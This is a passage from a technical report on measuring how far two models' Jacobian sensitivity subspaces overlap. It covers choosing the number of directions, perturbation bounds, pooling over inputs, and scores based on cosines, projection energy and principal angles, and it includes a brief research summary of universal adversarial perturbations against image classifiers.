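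The other failure involved CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn to match pictures with captions using an image network and a text network. The Jacobian vectors of different models did agree, with scores of 0.41 to 0.64. But image networks with random weights agreed just as well (0.40 to 0.77) when paired with the trained text network. When Murphy and Brostow removed the text network's contribution, the image networks' alignment with language models fell to 0.07 to 0.13 for CLIP and 0.02 to 0.03 for SigLIP2.

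They conclude that alignment seems to require a meaningful output, such as class labels or words, that is part of the model from end to end. One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. V-JEPA 2, a video network, also learned without labels, and its developers at Meta added a classifier afterwards while keeping the network's weights fixed. Yet its Jacobian vectors aligned with those of supervised video models as strongly as the supervised models aligned with one another. Its classifier has four attention layers before the linear layer, whereas the DINO networks had only a linear layer. V-JEPA 2 was also compared with other video models rather than with language models. Either difference might explain why V-JEPA 2 aligned and the DINO networks did not.

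## Choosing how many directions to keep and how many inputs to use

At a single image, the singular value decomposition ranks every input direction. To score the overlap between two models, we still have to choose how many top-ranked directions to include in each subspace and how to combine results across images, and either choice can turn a high score into a low one.

### Keeping as many directions as there are responses

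McNeal and Ratan Murty set $k=m=50$, one direction for each voxel. If the 50 voxel gradients are linearly independent, the perturbation subspace is the span of those gradients, which is the row space of the Jacobian. Each right singular vector $v_i=J^\top u_i/\sigma_i$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, so 50 perpendicular ones span the whole 50-dimensional row space. Any other orthonormal basis of the row space would give the same mean principal cosine.

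The singular values have dropped out, so a direction with hardly any effect on the response counts as much as the leading one. Take two models with three pixels and two responses:

$$J_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01&0\\1&-0.01&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.01\\1&0&-0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both models respond strongly to the first pixel, with a singular value of 1.41. Model A also responds faintly to the second pixel and model B to the third, each with a singular value of 0.014. For any perturbation of length 1, the changes in their responses differ by at most 0.02. With $k=1$ the overlap is perfect. With $k=m=2$ the models share one of their two directions, and the mean principal cosine is 0.5.

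Something similar could happen with real voxels. The 50 voxels in each comparison come from one brain region with a known preference, such as faces, so their gradients may be alike and a few directions may carry most of the response. The network can also limit the number of strong directions. An encoding model's Jacobian is the readout matrix times the Jacobian of the network's features, so it can't have a higher rank than the features do. With features like those of the CIFAR-10 network in *Neural Expansion*, which had at most 15 sizeable singular values, at least 35 of the 50 directions would be very weak. (The count varies a lot. A small network for handwritten digits in the same paper had 512 non-zero singular values, one for every unit in its last hidden layer.)

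McNeal and Ratan Murty's networks are mostly larger, and their features can come from earlier layers, so it's unclear how much weak directions affect their scores. Plotting the 50 singular values would show this. Weak directions can't entirely explain the low overlap they found between standard models, because the leading cosine, which doesn't depend on weak directions, was also near zero.

### Keeping only the strong directions

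The obvious alternative is a small fixed number, say $k=5$. This keeps weak directions out, but five directions may account for nearly all of one model's sensitivity and less than half of another's. A rule based on shares adapts to the model. It keeps the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_m^2}$$

reaches some threshold, such as 90%. The ratio has a concrete meaning. If we perturb the image with random noise, it is the fraction of the mean squared response that comes from the first $k$ directions. For the three-pixel model with singular values of 5 and 3, the first direction accounts for $25/34$, or 74%.

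The threshold is arbitrary, and changing it can change $k$ a lot. Suppose a model has 50 singular values that fall off as $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1{50}$. A 90% threshold keeps 5 directions, while a 99% threshold keeps 28. The rule can also give the two models different values of $k$. A larger subspace overlaps more with any other subspace, even a random one, so the simplest choice is to use the larger $k$ for both models.

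It is better to report the score for every $k$ from 1 to $m$. This takes almost no extra computation, because the score at $k$ can be computed from the top-left $k$-by-$k$ block of the table of inner products between the two models' singular vectors. In the example above, the curve would start at 1 and drop to 0.5, showing that the models agree on the strong direction and disagree on the weak one. The chance level also changes with $k$, so each point on the curve needs its own baseline.

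### When two singular values are nearly equal

Consider a model whose two responses depend on two pixels through

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix},$$

and ignore all other pixels. The leading direction is the first pixel. Now add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries:

$$J+E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix, the leading direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, where $\tan2\theta$ is twice the off-diagonal entry divided by the difference between the diagonal entries. Here $\tan2\theta=0.02/0.01=2$, so $\theta$ is about 32 degrees. The cosine between the old and new leading directions is 0.85, although the response to any unit step has changed by at most 0.01. If the second diagonal entry had been 0.5 instead of 0.99, the same change would have turned the leading direction by only 1.1 degrees.

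The subspace spanned by the first two directions hasn't moved at all. It is still the plane of the two pixels.

A theorem by Per-Åke Wedin covers the general case. Let $\|E\|$ be the largest response change that $E$ produces for a unit step, and let $\tilde\sigma_{k+1}$ be a singular value of the changed matrix. In the notation of Wang (2024), in *Analysis of Singular Subspaces Under Random Perturbations*, the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces satisfies

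$$\sin\theta_{\max}\le\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_k-\tilde\sigma_{k+1}},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The subspace can turn a long way only if the change in the matrix is large compared with the gap between the last singular value we keep and the first one we drop. For $k=1$ in the example, the denominator is $1-0.984=0.016$. The bound is therefore 0.62, or 38 degrees, not far above the actual 32. For $k=2$ the first dropped singular value is 0, and the bound is 0.6 degrees.

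Wedin's theorem extends an earlier one by Davis and Kahan on the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. We can apply the earlier theorem to $J^\top J$, but the relevant gap is then $\sigma_k^2-\sigma_{k+1}^2$ (Aghili, Ballout and colleagues, 2026, *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation*). In their original form, both theorems need singular values or eigenvalues from before and after the matrix changes. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) proves a version that needs only the gap of the original matrix, which helps when the exact change is unknown.

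These are worst-case bounds. Wang shows that random errors usually do less damage when the original matrix has low rank, because most of their effect depends on the size of $\sigma_k$ rather than the gap.

The matrix $E$ can represent rounding error, the error of a fast approximate decomposition, or the difference between two models that predict the same responses. In the last case, the theorem also gives a lower bound on how much the models differ, because $\|E\|$ must be at least $\sin\theta_{\max}$ times the gap. The first pair of three-pixel models in this report had perpendicular leading directions and singular values of 5 and 3, so their Jacobians must differ by at least $5-3=2$ for some unit step. The actual difference is 7.2. When the gap is tiny, the lower bound is close to zero, so a low leading cosine is weak evidence that the models differ.

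A score that compares single directions needs each $\sigma_k$ to be well separated from the singular values on both sides, because otherwise $v_k$ is unstable. A score that compares leading subspaces needs a gap only between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped, as *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) notes, so it is best to choose $k$ just before a drop in the singular values. With $k=m$, there is no next singular value, but the gap is then $\sigma_m$ itself. If the weakest of the 50 singular values is a thousandth of the strongest, an error of that size in the Jacobian is enough to replace the last direction with an arbitrary one.

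*SuperPCA* (2026), a paper on principal component analysis, describes another way to handle near-ties. It estimates a few strong signals using a subspace with more dimensions than there are signals, so the error depends on a larger gap further down the list. In the example with 1 and 0.99, the old leading direction is 32 degrees from the new one but lies entirely inside the new two-dimensional subspace. Projection energy compares the first model's leading direction with the second model's whole subspace, so it is robust to near-ties in the second model but not in the first.

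### Near-ties in a learned world model

In *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (October 2026), Vasilev and Nayak checked how much near-ties affected their results. They examined a network that takes recent camera images and a planned sequence of actions and predicts an embedding, or list of features, for the next image. They compared the network's sensitivity to small changes in the actions with that of the simulator it had learned from. To put both on the same scale, they rendered the simulator's result as an image and passed it through the network's image encoder.

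The inputs here are actions, which have only two coordinates in the Reacher task and five in the Cube task. Vasilev and Nayak estimated each Jacobian by nudging one coordinate at a time, up and down by 0.1% of half its range. They scaled $J^\top J$ so that its eigenvalues added up to 1, and kept only the states in which the first two eigenvalues differed by at least 0.1 in both the network and the simulator. For the leading plane in Cube, they applied the same threshold to the gap between the second and third eigenvalues.

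| Comparison | Median angle, all states | Median angle, filtered | States kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, leading direction | 36.0° | 35.8° | 454 of 458 |
| Cube, leading direction | 41.5° | 41.1° | 449 of 500 |
| Cube, leading plane (largest angle) | 40.3° | 34.7° | 302 of 500 |

Near-ties explain almost none of the disagreement about the leading direction. They may explain part of the disagreement about the plane, where filtering lowered the median angle by almost 6 degrees. But the filter also removed 40% of the states, which may differ from the rest in other ways. The 36-degree angle in Reacher is not strong evidence of agreement, since two random directions in a plane differ by 45 degrees on average.

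A wide gap doesn't guarantee that the Jacobian is right. When Vasilev and Nayak made the nudges ten times larger, the median angle between leading directions fell to 8.9 degrees in Reacher and 21.0 in Cube. On 50 Cube states, the network's leading direction moved by 0.01 degrees between the smallest and largest nudges, but the simulator's moved by 39. So at least one of these nudge sizes gives a poor estimate of the simulator's derivative, and the study doesn't establish which. In Reacher, the size of the nudge hardly affected the sensitivity of the arm's physical position but greatly affected the sensitivity of the embedding. This suggests that the problem arises when the simulator draws the image or when the encoder processes it. Anyone who estimates a Jacobian from finite nudges should repeat the estimate with another size.

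### Combining several inputs

Every score so far compares two models at one input. The Jacobian changes with the input, so a study needs many inputs and a way to combine them. McNeal and Ratan Murty define the perturbation subspace at a single image but don't explain how they combined images in their reported scores. There are three natural ways to combine them, each suited to a different question.

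The first is to score the overlap at each input and then average the scores. This measures how far the models agree at a typical input. The second is to stack the Jacobians from all $n$ inputs into one tall matrix with $nm$ rows, and to compare the models' stacks. Multiplying the stack by its own transpose gives

$$J_{\text{stack}}^\top J_{\text{stack}}=\sum_{j=1}^nJ(x_j)^\top J(x_j),$$

so the right singular vectors of the stack are the eigenvectors of the average of $J^\top J$. The leading one is the single perturbation that has the largest mean squared effect over the whole set of inputs. The third way is to average the Jacobians themselves and to decompose the average, $\bar J$.

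Pooling can hide complete disagreement between two models. Suppose a model with two pixels and two responses has the Jacobian $\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$ at one image and $\operatorname{diag}(1,2)$ at another, and a second model has the same Jacobians with the images swapped. The models' leading directions are perpendicular at each image, so the average leading cosine is 0. But both models have the same average Jacobian and the same average $J^\top J$, so they are identical under every pooled comparison.

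Vasilev and Nayak tested whether comparing the matrices at the same input matters. They measured the distance between the scaled $J^\top J$ matrices of the network and the simulator, first at the same state and then with the simulator's matrix taken from a different, randomly chosen state. The median distance in Cube was 0.508 for matched states and 0.560 for shuffled ones. In Reacher, it was 0.465 for matched states and 0.530 for shuffled ones. The network's sensitivity therefore changes from state to state as the simulator's does, but only slightly, and a pooled comparison would not have shown this.

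The difference between stacking and averaging $J$ is about signs. If a response has gradient $g$ at one input and $-g$ at another, the average gradient is zero. In the stack, each contributes $gg^\top$, because the two minus signs cancel, and $g$ remains the leading direction. For example, take a model with one response and two pixels,

$$r(a,b)=a^2+0.1\,b.$$

Its gradient is $(2,\,0.1)$ at $a=1$ and $(-2,\,0.1)$ at $a=-1$. The average gradient is $(0,\,0.1)$, so the leading direction of the average Jacobian is $b$. The average of $J^\top J$ is $\operatorname{diag}(4,\,0.01)$, so the leading direction of the stack is $a$. At each input, the leading direction is within 3 degrees of $a$. This case is not unusual, because a unit that responds to an edge regardless of which side is brighter behaves like $a^2$.

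An exact formula relates the two. With a bar for the average over inputs,

$$\overline{J^\top J}=\bar J^\top\bar J+\overline{(J-\bar J)^\top(J-\bar J)}.$$

The stack includes both the part of the sensitivity that is constant across inputs and the part that varies, while the average Jacobian keeps only the constant part. In the example, the term for the constant part is $\operatorname{diag}(0,\,0.01)$ and the term for the varying part is $\operatorname{diag}(4,\,0)$.

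The stack adds up squared sensitivities, so an image where the model is ten times as sensitive counts a hundred times as much. Scaling each $J^\top J$ to the same trace before adding them prevents this. The number of rows also grows with the number of images, so the rule $k=m$ has no obvious equivalent. With 50 voxels and 150,528 pixel values, the gradients from 3,011 images can span the whole image space. If we then kept all of their directions, every pair of models would have a perfect score.

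### One perturbation for many images

Stacked Jacobians first proved useful for attacking image classifiers. In 2017 Khrulkov and Oseledets used their stacks of 64 hidden-layer Jacobians to find universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that change a classifier's answer when added to most images. They computed $(p,q)$-singular vectors with $p=\infty$ and $q=10$, limited the patterns to brightness changes of at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested them on 50,000 images.

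The fooling rate is the percentage of images on which the pattern changes the predicted class. The best patterns reached 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50. An earlier method needed roughly 3,000 images for similar rates. The patterns also fooled networks other than the one they came from, sometimes more often than the target network's own pattern did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all the networks detect edges in their early layers and that the patterns, which look like edges, disrupt this.

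This is early evidence that different networks share some sensitive directions, at least when pooled over many images. It is indirect because the patterns aren't ordinary singular vectors, there is only one per layer, and a pattern can fool a second network without being close to that network's most effective direction. The size of the singular value was also a poor guide to the fooling rate within a network. In VGG-19, the layer with the most effective pattern had a singular value of 785, while another layer had a singular value of 3,064 but a fooling rate of only 52%.

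Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, restricted the pattern to 5% of the pixels. Their algorithm is power iteration with an extra step that sets all but the largest entries to zero, keeping fewer entries as it proceeds. A sparse pattern computed from 256 images fooled ResNet-101 on 94.6% of test images, compared with 50.1% for the original dense method. For a vision transformer the rates were 52.5% and 26.0%, and for EfficientNet-B3 only 15.2% and 13.5%. They report that the sparse patterns transfer well between models.

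The comparison favours the sparse method, because its patterns could change a pixel by the full brightness range while the dense ones were limited to 10/255 of it. If both patterns change every pixel they are allowed to by the maximum amount, the sparse pattern has 5.7 times the Euclidean norm of the dense one. The results show that changing a few pixels is enough to fool most of these networks, but not that sparse directions are more effective than dense ones of the same norm.

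### What survives when the Jacobians are averaged

Averaging $J$ itself has become common in work on language models. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses an average over many texts and word positions, like the one Murphy and Brostow computed, to translate a hidden state into words. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions such an average favours. For a unit direction $v$, they write the strength of the averaged response as a product:

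$$\|\bar Jv\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average length of the response to a step along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction of that length left after averaging over later positions in the same text, and the context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction of the remainder left after averaging over texts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, and are 1 when all the responses point the same way. An image classifier has no word positions, so only the magnitude and the context coherence apply. In the two-pixel example, $a$ has magnitude 2 and coherence 0, while $b$ has magnitude 0.1 and coherence 1, so $b$ ranks higher because its response keeps a length of 0.1 after averaging and the response to $a$ averages to zero.

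If two models have similar leading directions in their averaged Jacobians, they share directions whose effect is consistent across inputs. They may still differ completely in directions whose effect is stronger but changes sign from one input to the next.

Averaging can also create near-ties. Ostrow and colleagues constructed matrices that share the same singular directions and the same steeply falling singular values, but each matrix assigns the values to the directions at random. The average of many such matrices has the same singular value in every direction, so it has no leading direction. Stacking doesn't help here, because the averages of the squared singular values are also equal, but scoring each input separately does. They also computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the singular values and directions of the average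 could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

The theory was tested on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three independent hidden processes. The processes differed in how long they persist (magnitude), how fast they rotate through their states (lag coherence), or how consistently the text reveals them (context coherence). The averaged Jacobian ranked the processes in the predicted order almost every time. The fit was worst for context coherence, where one process should have cancelled out entirely but the transformers responded to it much more consistently than the optimal predictor would. This test has so far been run only on toy models.

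### How many inputs are enough

A few inputs can be enough to estimate the leading direction of a stack. Khrulkov and Oseledets got a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19 with 16 images, close to the 60% they got with 64. A whole subspace is harder to estimate. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) analyses the average of $gg^\top$ over random inputs for a function with one response, and relates the accuracy of the estimated subspace to the gaps between the eigenvalues. It recommends checking the estimate with the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the existing gradients, with repeats allowed, and measures how far the new sample's subspace is from the original. Repeating this many times shows how stable the subspace is. But the bootstrap can't reveal a systematic error in the gradients, and the paper's examples include inaccurate subspaces caused by poor finite-difference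 estimates.

A simpler check is to split the inputs into two halves and compare the subspaces the same model produces from each. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, did this for the gradients used to train language models. These are derivatives with respect to weights, not inputs, but the same method and problem apply to input derivatives. Some training methods save memory by keeping only the top 128 singular directions of each gradient matrix. For a model with 160 million parameters, Thomas computed those directions from two separate halves of a batch. The distance between the two subspaces was 0.725 of the maximum possible, which corresponds to a mean principal cosine of about 0.47, and only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.

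This happened because the cutoff fell where there was no clear gap between singular values. Neighbouring values around the 128th differed by only about 0.5%. Averaging more data didn't fix this. If the weak directions had been pure noise, averaging 64 gradients would have shrunk their singular values by a factor of 8. They shrank by a factor of only 2.5 to 4, because they contained much real signal, spread thinly over many directions. The effect appeared in language models of several families and sizes, and more weakly in a vision transformer.

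The split-half score works as a ceiling for comparisons between models. If one model's subspace has an overlap of only 0.47 with itself on fresh inputs, a score of 0.45 with another model is hardly evidence of a difference. The number of reproducible directions also suggests a value for $k$, here 39 rather than 128. The Jacobian of a fixed network at a single image has no sampling noise and is exact up to rounding, so the choice of $k$ there depends on the gaps between singular values and on how much weight the weak directions deserve.

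## Scoring the overlap with cosines, projection energy and principal angles

After we choose $k$, each model has $k$ perpendicular unit vectors at each image. Model A's vectors are the columns of a matrix $V_A$, and model B's are the columns of $V_B$. The product $M=V_A^\top V_B$ is a $k$-by-$k$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the cosine between A's $i$-th direction and B's $j$-th. We compute all three overlap scores from this matrix.

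A small example will do for all of them. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be unit changes to three pixels, and take $k=2$:

$$v_{A1}=e_1,\quad v_{A2}=e_2,\qquad v_{B1}=e_2,\quad v_{B2}=0.6\,e_1+0.8\,e_3.$$

Model A is most sensitive to the first pixel, then to the second. Model B is most sensitive to the second pixel, then to a mixture of the first and third. Their table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

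### Leading cosine

The leading cosine is $|v_{A1}^\top v_{B1}|$, the top-left entry of the table without its sign. In the example it is 0.

We drop the cosine's sign because it is arbitrary. $v_1$ and $-v_1$ are equally effective, and a singular value routine may return either. If we averaged signed cosines over many images, positive and negative values could cancel even for two identical models. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) defines the angle between two unit vectors using the absolute value of their cosine, so the angle never exceeds 90 degrees.

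Dropping the sign loses information when a model has only one response. The model's leading direction is then its gradient, up to sign, and the sign shows which way along that direction the response increases. Two models with opposite gradients therefore have a leading cosine of 1, even though any small step that raises one model's response lowers the other's.

The leading cosine stays the same if we swap the models. It depends only on the top direction in each list, so in the example it is 0 even though B's top direction is A's second.

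### Projection energy

Projection energy makes up for part of this by comparing A's leading direction with B's whole subspace:

$$\|V_B^\top v_{A1}\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^k(v_{Bj}^\top v_{A1})^2.$$

This is the sum of the squared entries in the first row of the table, here $0^2+0.6^2=0.36$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remaining 0.64 is the squared length of the part of $v_{A1}$ that lies outside B's subspace. (McNeal and Ratan Murty write the formula as $\|V_BV_B^\top v_{A1}\|^2$. The extra $V_B$ turns the coefficients back into an image and doesn't change their length, so the number is the same.)

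If we instead project B's leading direction onto A's subspace, we use the first column of the table, and the energy is $0^2+1^2=1$. B's leading direction lies entirely inside A's subspace, but A's leading direction lies mostly outside B's subspace. A study that reports projection energy should therefore state which model's direction it projected, or report both values.

Projection energy is a sum that includes the squared leading cosine, so it is at least as large as that square. It can still be smaller than the leading cosine, since two models with a leading cosine of 0.3 could have a projection energy as low as 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

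Some fields use the ratio of lengths without squaring it. In *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, Bonte and Vannitsem (2026) measure how much of a weather forecast's error lies in the subspace spanned by the differences among 50 alternative forecasts. They divide the length of the error's projection onto that subspace by the length of the error, which would give 0.6 in the example rather than 0.36. For forecasts several days ahead they get about 0.7, or about 0.5 as an energy. They also found the same quantity under several names in earlier weather papers, and apparently not everyone had noticed that it was the same.

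### Principal angles

Two whole subspaces can be compared by their principal angles. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a unit vector $a$ in A's subspace and a unit vector $b$ in B's, so its cosine is the largest possible value of $|a^\top b|$. Each later angle comes from the same search, restricted to vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. After $k$ rounds there are $k$ angles, in increasing order, and $k$ pairs of vectors, called principal vectors. Camille Jordan introduced these angles in 1875, and in 1936 Harold Hotelling brought their cosines into statistics as canonical correlations.

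In the example, both subspaces contain $e_2$, so the first angle is 0 and its cosine is 1. The only direction left in A's plane is $e_1$, and the only one left in B's is $0.6\,e_1+0.8\,e_3$. Their cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The mean principal cosine is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\cos\theta_i=\frac{1+0.6}{2}=0.8.$$

Searching for pairs one at a time would be slow with 50 dimensions, but there is no need to do so. As Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, showed, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $M$. To see why, write the two vectors as $a=V_Ay$ and $b=V_Bz$. The columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $y$ and $z$ also have length 1, and

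$$a^\top b=y^\top V_A^\top V_B\,z=y^\top Mz.$$

For a given $z$, the product is largest when $y$ points along $Mz$, and it then equals $\|Mz\|$. The largest possible $\|Mz\|$ is the first singular value of $M$, for the same reason that $v_1$ is the most effective perturbation of an image. Later rounds of the search give the later singular values in the same way. In the example, $M^\top M=\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.36)$, so the singular values are 1 and 0.6.

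These singular values measure alignment and are separate from those of the Jacobians, which measure sensitivity.

The principal angles don't depend on how the directions are ranked within each subspace. If we swap B's two directions in the example, the leading cosine rises from 0 to 0.6 and the projection energy of B's leading direction falls from 1 to 0.36. The principal cosines stay at 1 and 0.6.

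Comparing the directions that two models ignore is a poor idea, because the non-zero angles between two subspaces are the same as those between the sets of directions perpendicular to them, a known result that Zhu and Knyazev list. With 50 sensitive directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, each model's ignored subspace has 150,478 dimensions. At least 150,428 of the principal angles between the two ignored subspaces are exactly zero, so the mean principal cosine is above 0.999 for any two models.

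### Mean cosine and mean squared cosine

Projection energy and principal angles are closely related. Let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be A's principal vectors and write A's leading direction as $v_{A1}=c_1a_1+\dots+c_ka_k$. The projections of the principal vectors onto B's subspace are perpendicular to one another and have lengths $\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k$. Hence

$$\|V_B^\top v_{A1}\|^2=c_1^2\cos^2\theta_1+\dots+c_k^2\cos^2\theta_k.$$

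Since the weights $c_i^2$ add up to 1, projection energy is a weighted average of the squared principal cosines. In the example, $v_{A1}$ happens to be the second principal vector, so the second weight is 1 and the projection energy is $0.6^2=0.36$.

If we compute the projection energy of every one of A's directions, not just the leading one, and take the plain average, the weights even out:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\|V_B^\top v_{Ai}\|^2=\frac1k\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\cos^2\theta_i.$$

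The last step holds because the squared entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values. In the example, A's two directions have energies of 0.36 and 1, and B's have energies of 1 and 0.36. Both pairs average 0.68, so the average doesn't depend on which model supplies the directions. This average is the mean squared principal cosine. It is also the expected projection energy of a direction drawn at random from either subspace, which makes it easier to interpret than the mean principal cosine of 0.8.

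Both versions are in use. McNeal and Ratan Murty average the cosines, while *Compact but Moving* averages their squares. Unless every cosine is 0 or 1, the squared score is lower. If $s$ is the mean squared cosine and $c$ is the mean cosine, then

$$s\le c\le\sqrt s.$$

The mean cosine and the mean squared cosine can differ by a large factor when the overlap is small. If all 50 principal cosines are 0.1, the mean cosine is 0.1 and the mean squared cosine is 0.01, so two papers could report scores that differ tenfold for the same pair of models. Squaring also changes the expected score for unrelated subspaces.

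The mean cosine and the mean squared cosine can rank pairs of models differently. If one pair has principal cosines of 1 and 0, and another has 0.6 and 0.6, the mean cosine is higher for the second pair (0.6 against 0.5), but the mean squared cosine is higher for the first (0.5 against 0.36). Squaring favours models that share a few directions exactly over models that share many directions roughly. Converting one score into the other requires the individual angles.

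Some papers instead report a distance, commonly the root mean square of $\sin\theta_i$. A distance $d$ of this kind corresponds to a mean squared cosine of $1-d^2$. If the distance of 0.725 that Thomas found between two half-batches of gradients is of this kind, then the overlap of 0.47 given earlier is a mean squared cosine, and the mean principal cosine could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.69.

### What a score of 0 or 1 means

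McNeal and Ratan Murty write that all three of their scores run from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. This is true of the mean principal cosine when the subspaces have the same dimension, but the other two scores can reach 0 or 1 for other reasons.

| Score | Value in the example | Effect of swapping the models | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cosine | 0 | None | The leading directions are perpendicular | The leading directions lie on the same line |
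| Projection energy of A's leading direction | 0.36 | Becomes 1 | A's leading direction is perpendicular to all of B's subspace | A's leading direction lies inside B's subspace |
| Mean principal cosine | 0.8 | None | The subspaces are orthogonal | The subspaces are identical, if their dimensions are equal |
| Mean squared principal cosine | 0.68 | None | The subspaces are orthogonal | The subspaces are identical, if their dimensions are equal |

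The two earlier models that shared their strong direction but not their weak one have a leading cosine of 1 and a projection energy of 1 both from A to B and from B to A, but their mean principal cosine is 0.5. If A's directions are instead $e_1$ and $e_2$, and B's are $e_2$ and $e_1$, in that order, the planes are identical but the leading cosine is 0.

A mean cosine of 1 implies identical subspaces only if their dimensions are equal, because two subspaces have only as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions. If we keep both of A's directions in the worked example but only $e_2$ from B, the single angle is zero and the mean cosine is 1, even though A has a direction that B lacks. Averaging projection energies reveals the mismatch, since the average is 1 for B's one direction projected onto A but 0.5 for A's two directions projected onto B. We can also divide the sum of the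 cosines by the larger dimension, so that a score of 1 again requires identical subspaces. Dimensions can differ unintentionally, for example when a 90% rule gives a different $k$ for each model or when some of a model's voxel gradients are linearly dependent.

Bonte and Vannitsem encountered this when they checked whether 50 forecasts were enough to determine a subspace. They drew smaller sets of 5, 10 and 20 forecasts from the same 50. Apart from small differences in the average forecast, the smaller subspaces lie inside the larger one, so all the principal angles would have been zero whether or not the estimate was stable. They instead compared the four leading directions of each set and found that the angles were still shrinking as they added forecasts.

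### The smallest and largest angles

The same average can come from very different sets of angles. In one test case, Björck and Golub compared two 13-dimensional subspaces, both made up of lists of 26 numbers. One contains the lists whose entries are equal in consecutive pairs, and the other contains the values of polynomials of degree 12 or less at 26 evenly spaced points. The mean principal cosine is 0.81, almost the same as in the three-pixel example, but the angles range from 0 to 89 degrees. The smallest is 0 because both subspaces contain the constant lists. Eleven of the 13 cosines are above 0.76, and the other two are 0.06 and 0.02.

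Two subspaces have a direction in common if their smallest angle is zero, and the number of zero angles is the number of dimensions they share. In a space with few dimensions, some sharing is unavoidable. Two planes in three dimensions always meet in a line, so their first angle is zero and only the second is informative, as Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) note in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*. The worked example has only three pixels, so the principal cosine of 1 was inevitable and the mean could not have been below 0.5. More generally, two $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $p$-dimensional space share at least $2k-p$ dimensions. For 50 directions among 150,528 pixel values, that number is negative, so the subspaces need not overlap. Forced overlap can matter when the shared input is a short list of stimulus coordinates.

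The largest angle measures the worst case. When the dimensions are equal, its squared cosine is the lowest projection energy of any direction in either subspace. Shah and Cortés (2026), in *Subspace Pruning via Principal Vectors for Accurate Koopman-Based Approximations*, use the sine of this angle to judge linear models of nonlinear systems. They compare a subspace of functions of the system's state with the subspace that those functions become after one time step. The sine equals the worst relative error of the model's one-step predictions. It is zero if the later subspace lies inside the original, even if the later one is smaller, and the predictions are then exact. For comparing two vision models, the largest angle is a harsh measure, since one unshared direction out of 50 makes it 90 degrees even when the mean principal cosine is 0.98.

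Plotting all the angles is therefore better than choosing one summary. Gallego and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys performing several wrist and grasping tasks, and found a 12-dimensional subspace of neural activity for each task. These subspaces lie in the space of neurons, not inputs, but the calculation is the same. The three smallest angles between tasks averaged 8.4, 11.3 and 15.1 degrees, well below the significance thresholds of 31.0, 38.9 and 44.6 degrees derived from artificial data. In the example sessions, only the two largest of the 12 angles were as big as the artificial data would produce, so the tasks shared most but not all of their activity patterns.

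Bonte and Vannitsem found a much more gradual pattern when they compared a physical weather model with an AI model started from the same initial conditions. Each model's 50 forecasts span 49 dimensions in a 129,600-dimensional space. The principal angles all began at zero, and after 50 hours they were evenly spread between 20 and 90 degrees. Such a spread gives a mean cosine of about 0.54 and a mean squared cosine of about 0.37. Neither average shows that the models agree closely on some patterns and not at all on others.

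They also paired forecasts that had started from the same small disturbance. The angle between the two forecasts in a pair rose quickly to about 50 degrees, stayed there until hour 50, and then climbed steadily towards 90, although the principal angles had already levelled off. So two models can still share part of a subspace after directions that once matched have become nearly perpendicular. Comparing only direction 1 with direction 1, direction 2 with direction 2, and so on would miss the shared part.

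### Rounding errors and unreliable angles

Very small angles are hard to recover from their cosines, because $\cos\theta$ is about $1-\theta^2/2$ near zero. The cosine rounds to exactly 1 for angles below about $10^{-8}$ radians in 64-bit arithmetic and below about $2.4\times10^{-4}$ radians (0.014 degrees) in 32-bit arithmetic. Errors in computing the inner products reduce the accuracy further.

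Björck and Golub avoid the loss of precision at small angles by computing sines. The matrix $V_B-V_AM$ contains the part of each of B's directions that lies outside A's subspace, and its singular values are the sines of the principal angles. Near zero, $\sin\theta$ is about $\theta$, so no precision is lost. Near 90 degrees, the sine barely changes and the cosine is reliable, so a good program uses sines for small angles and cosines for large ones. According to Knyazev in *subspace.m*, a replacement for a standard MATLAB routine, older versions of that routine failed for angles below $10^{-8}$ and later versions failed close to a right angle.

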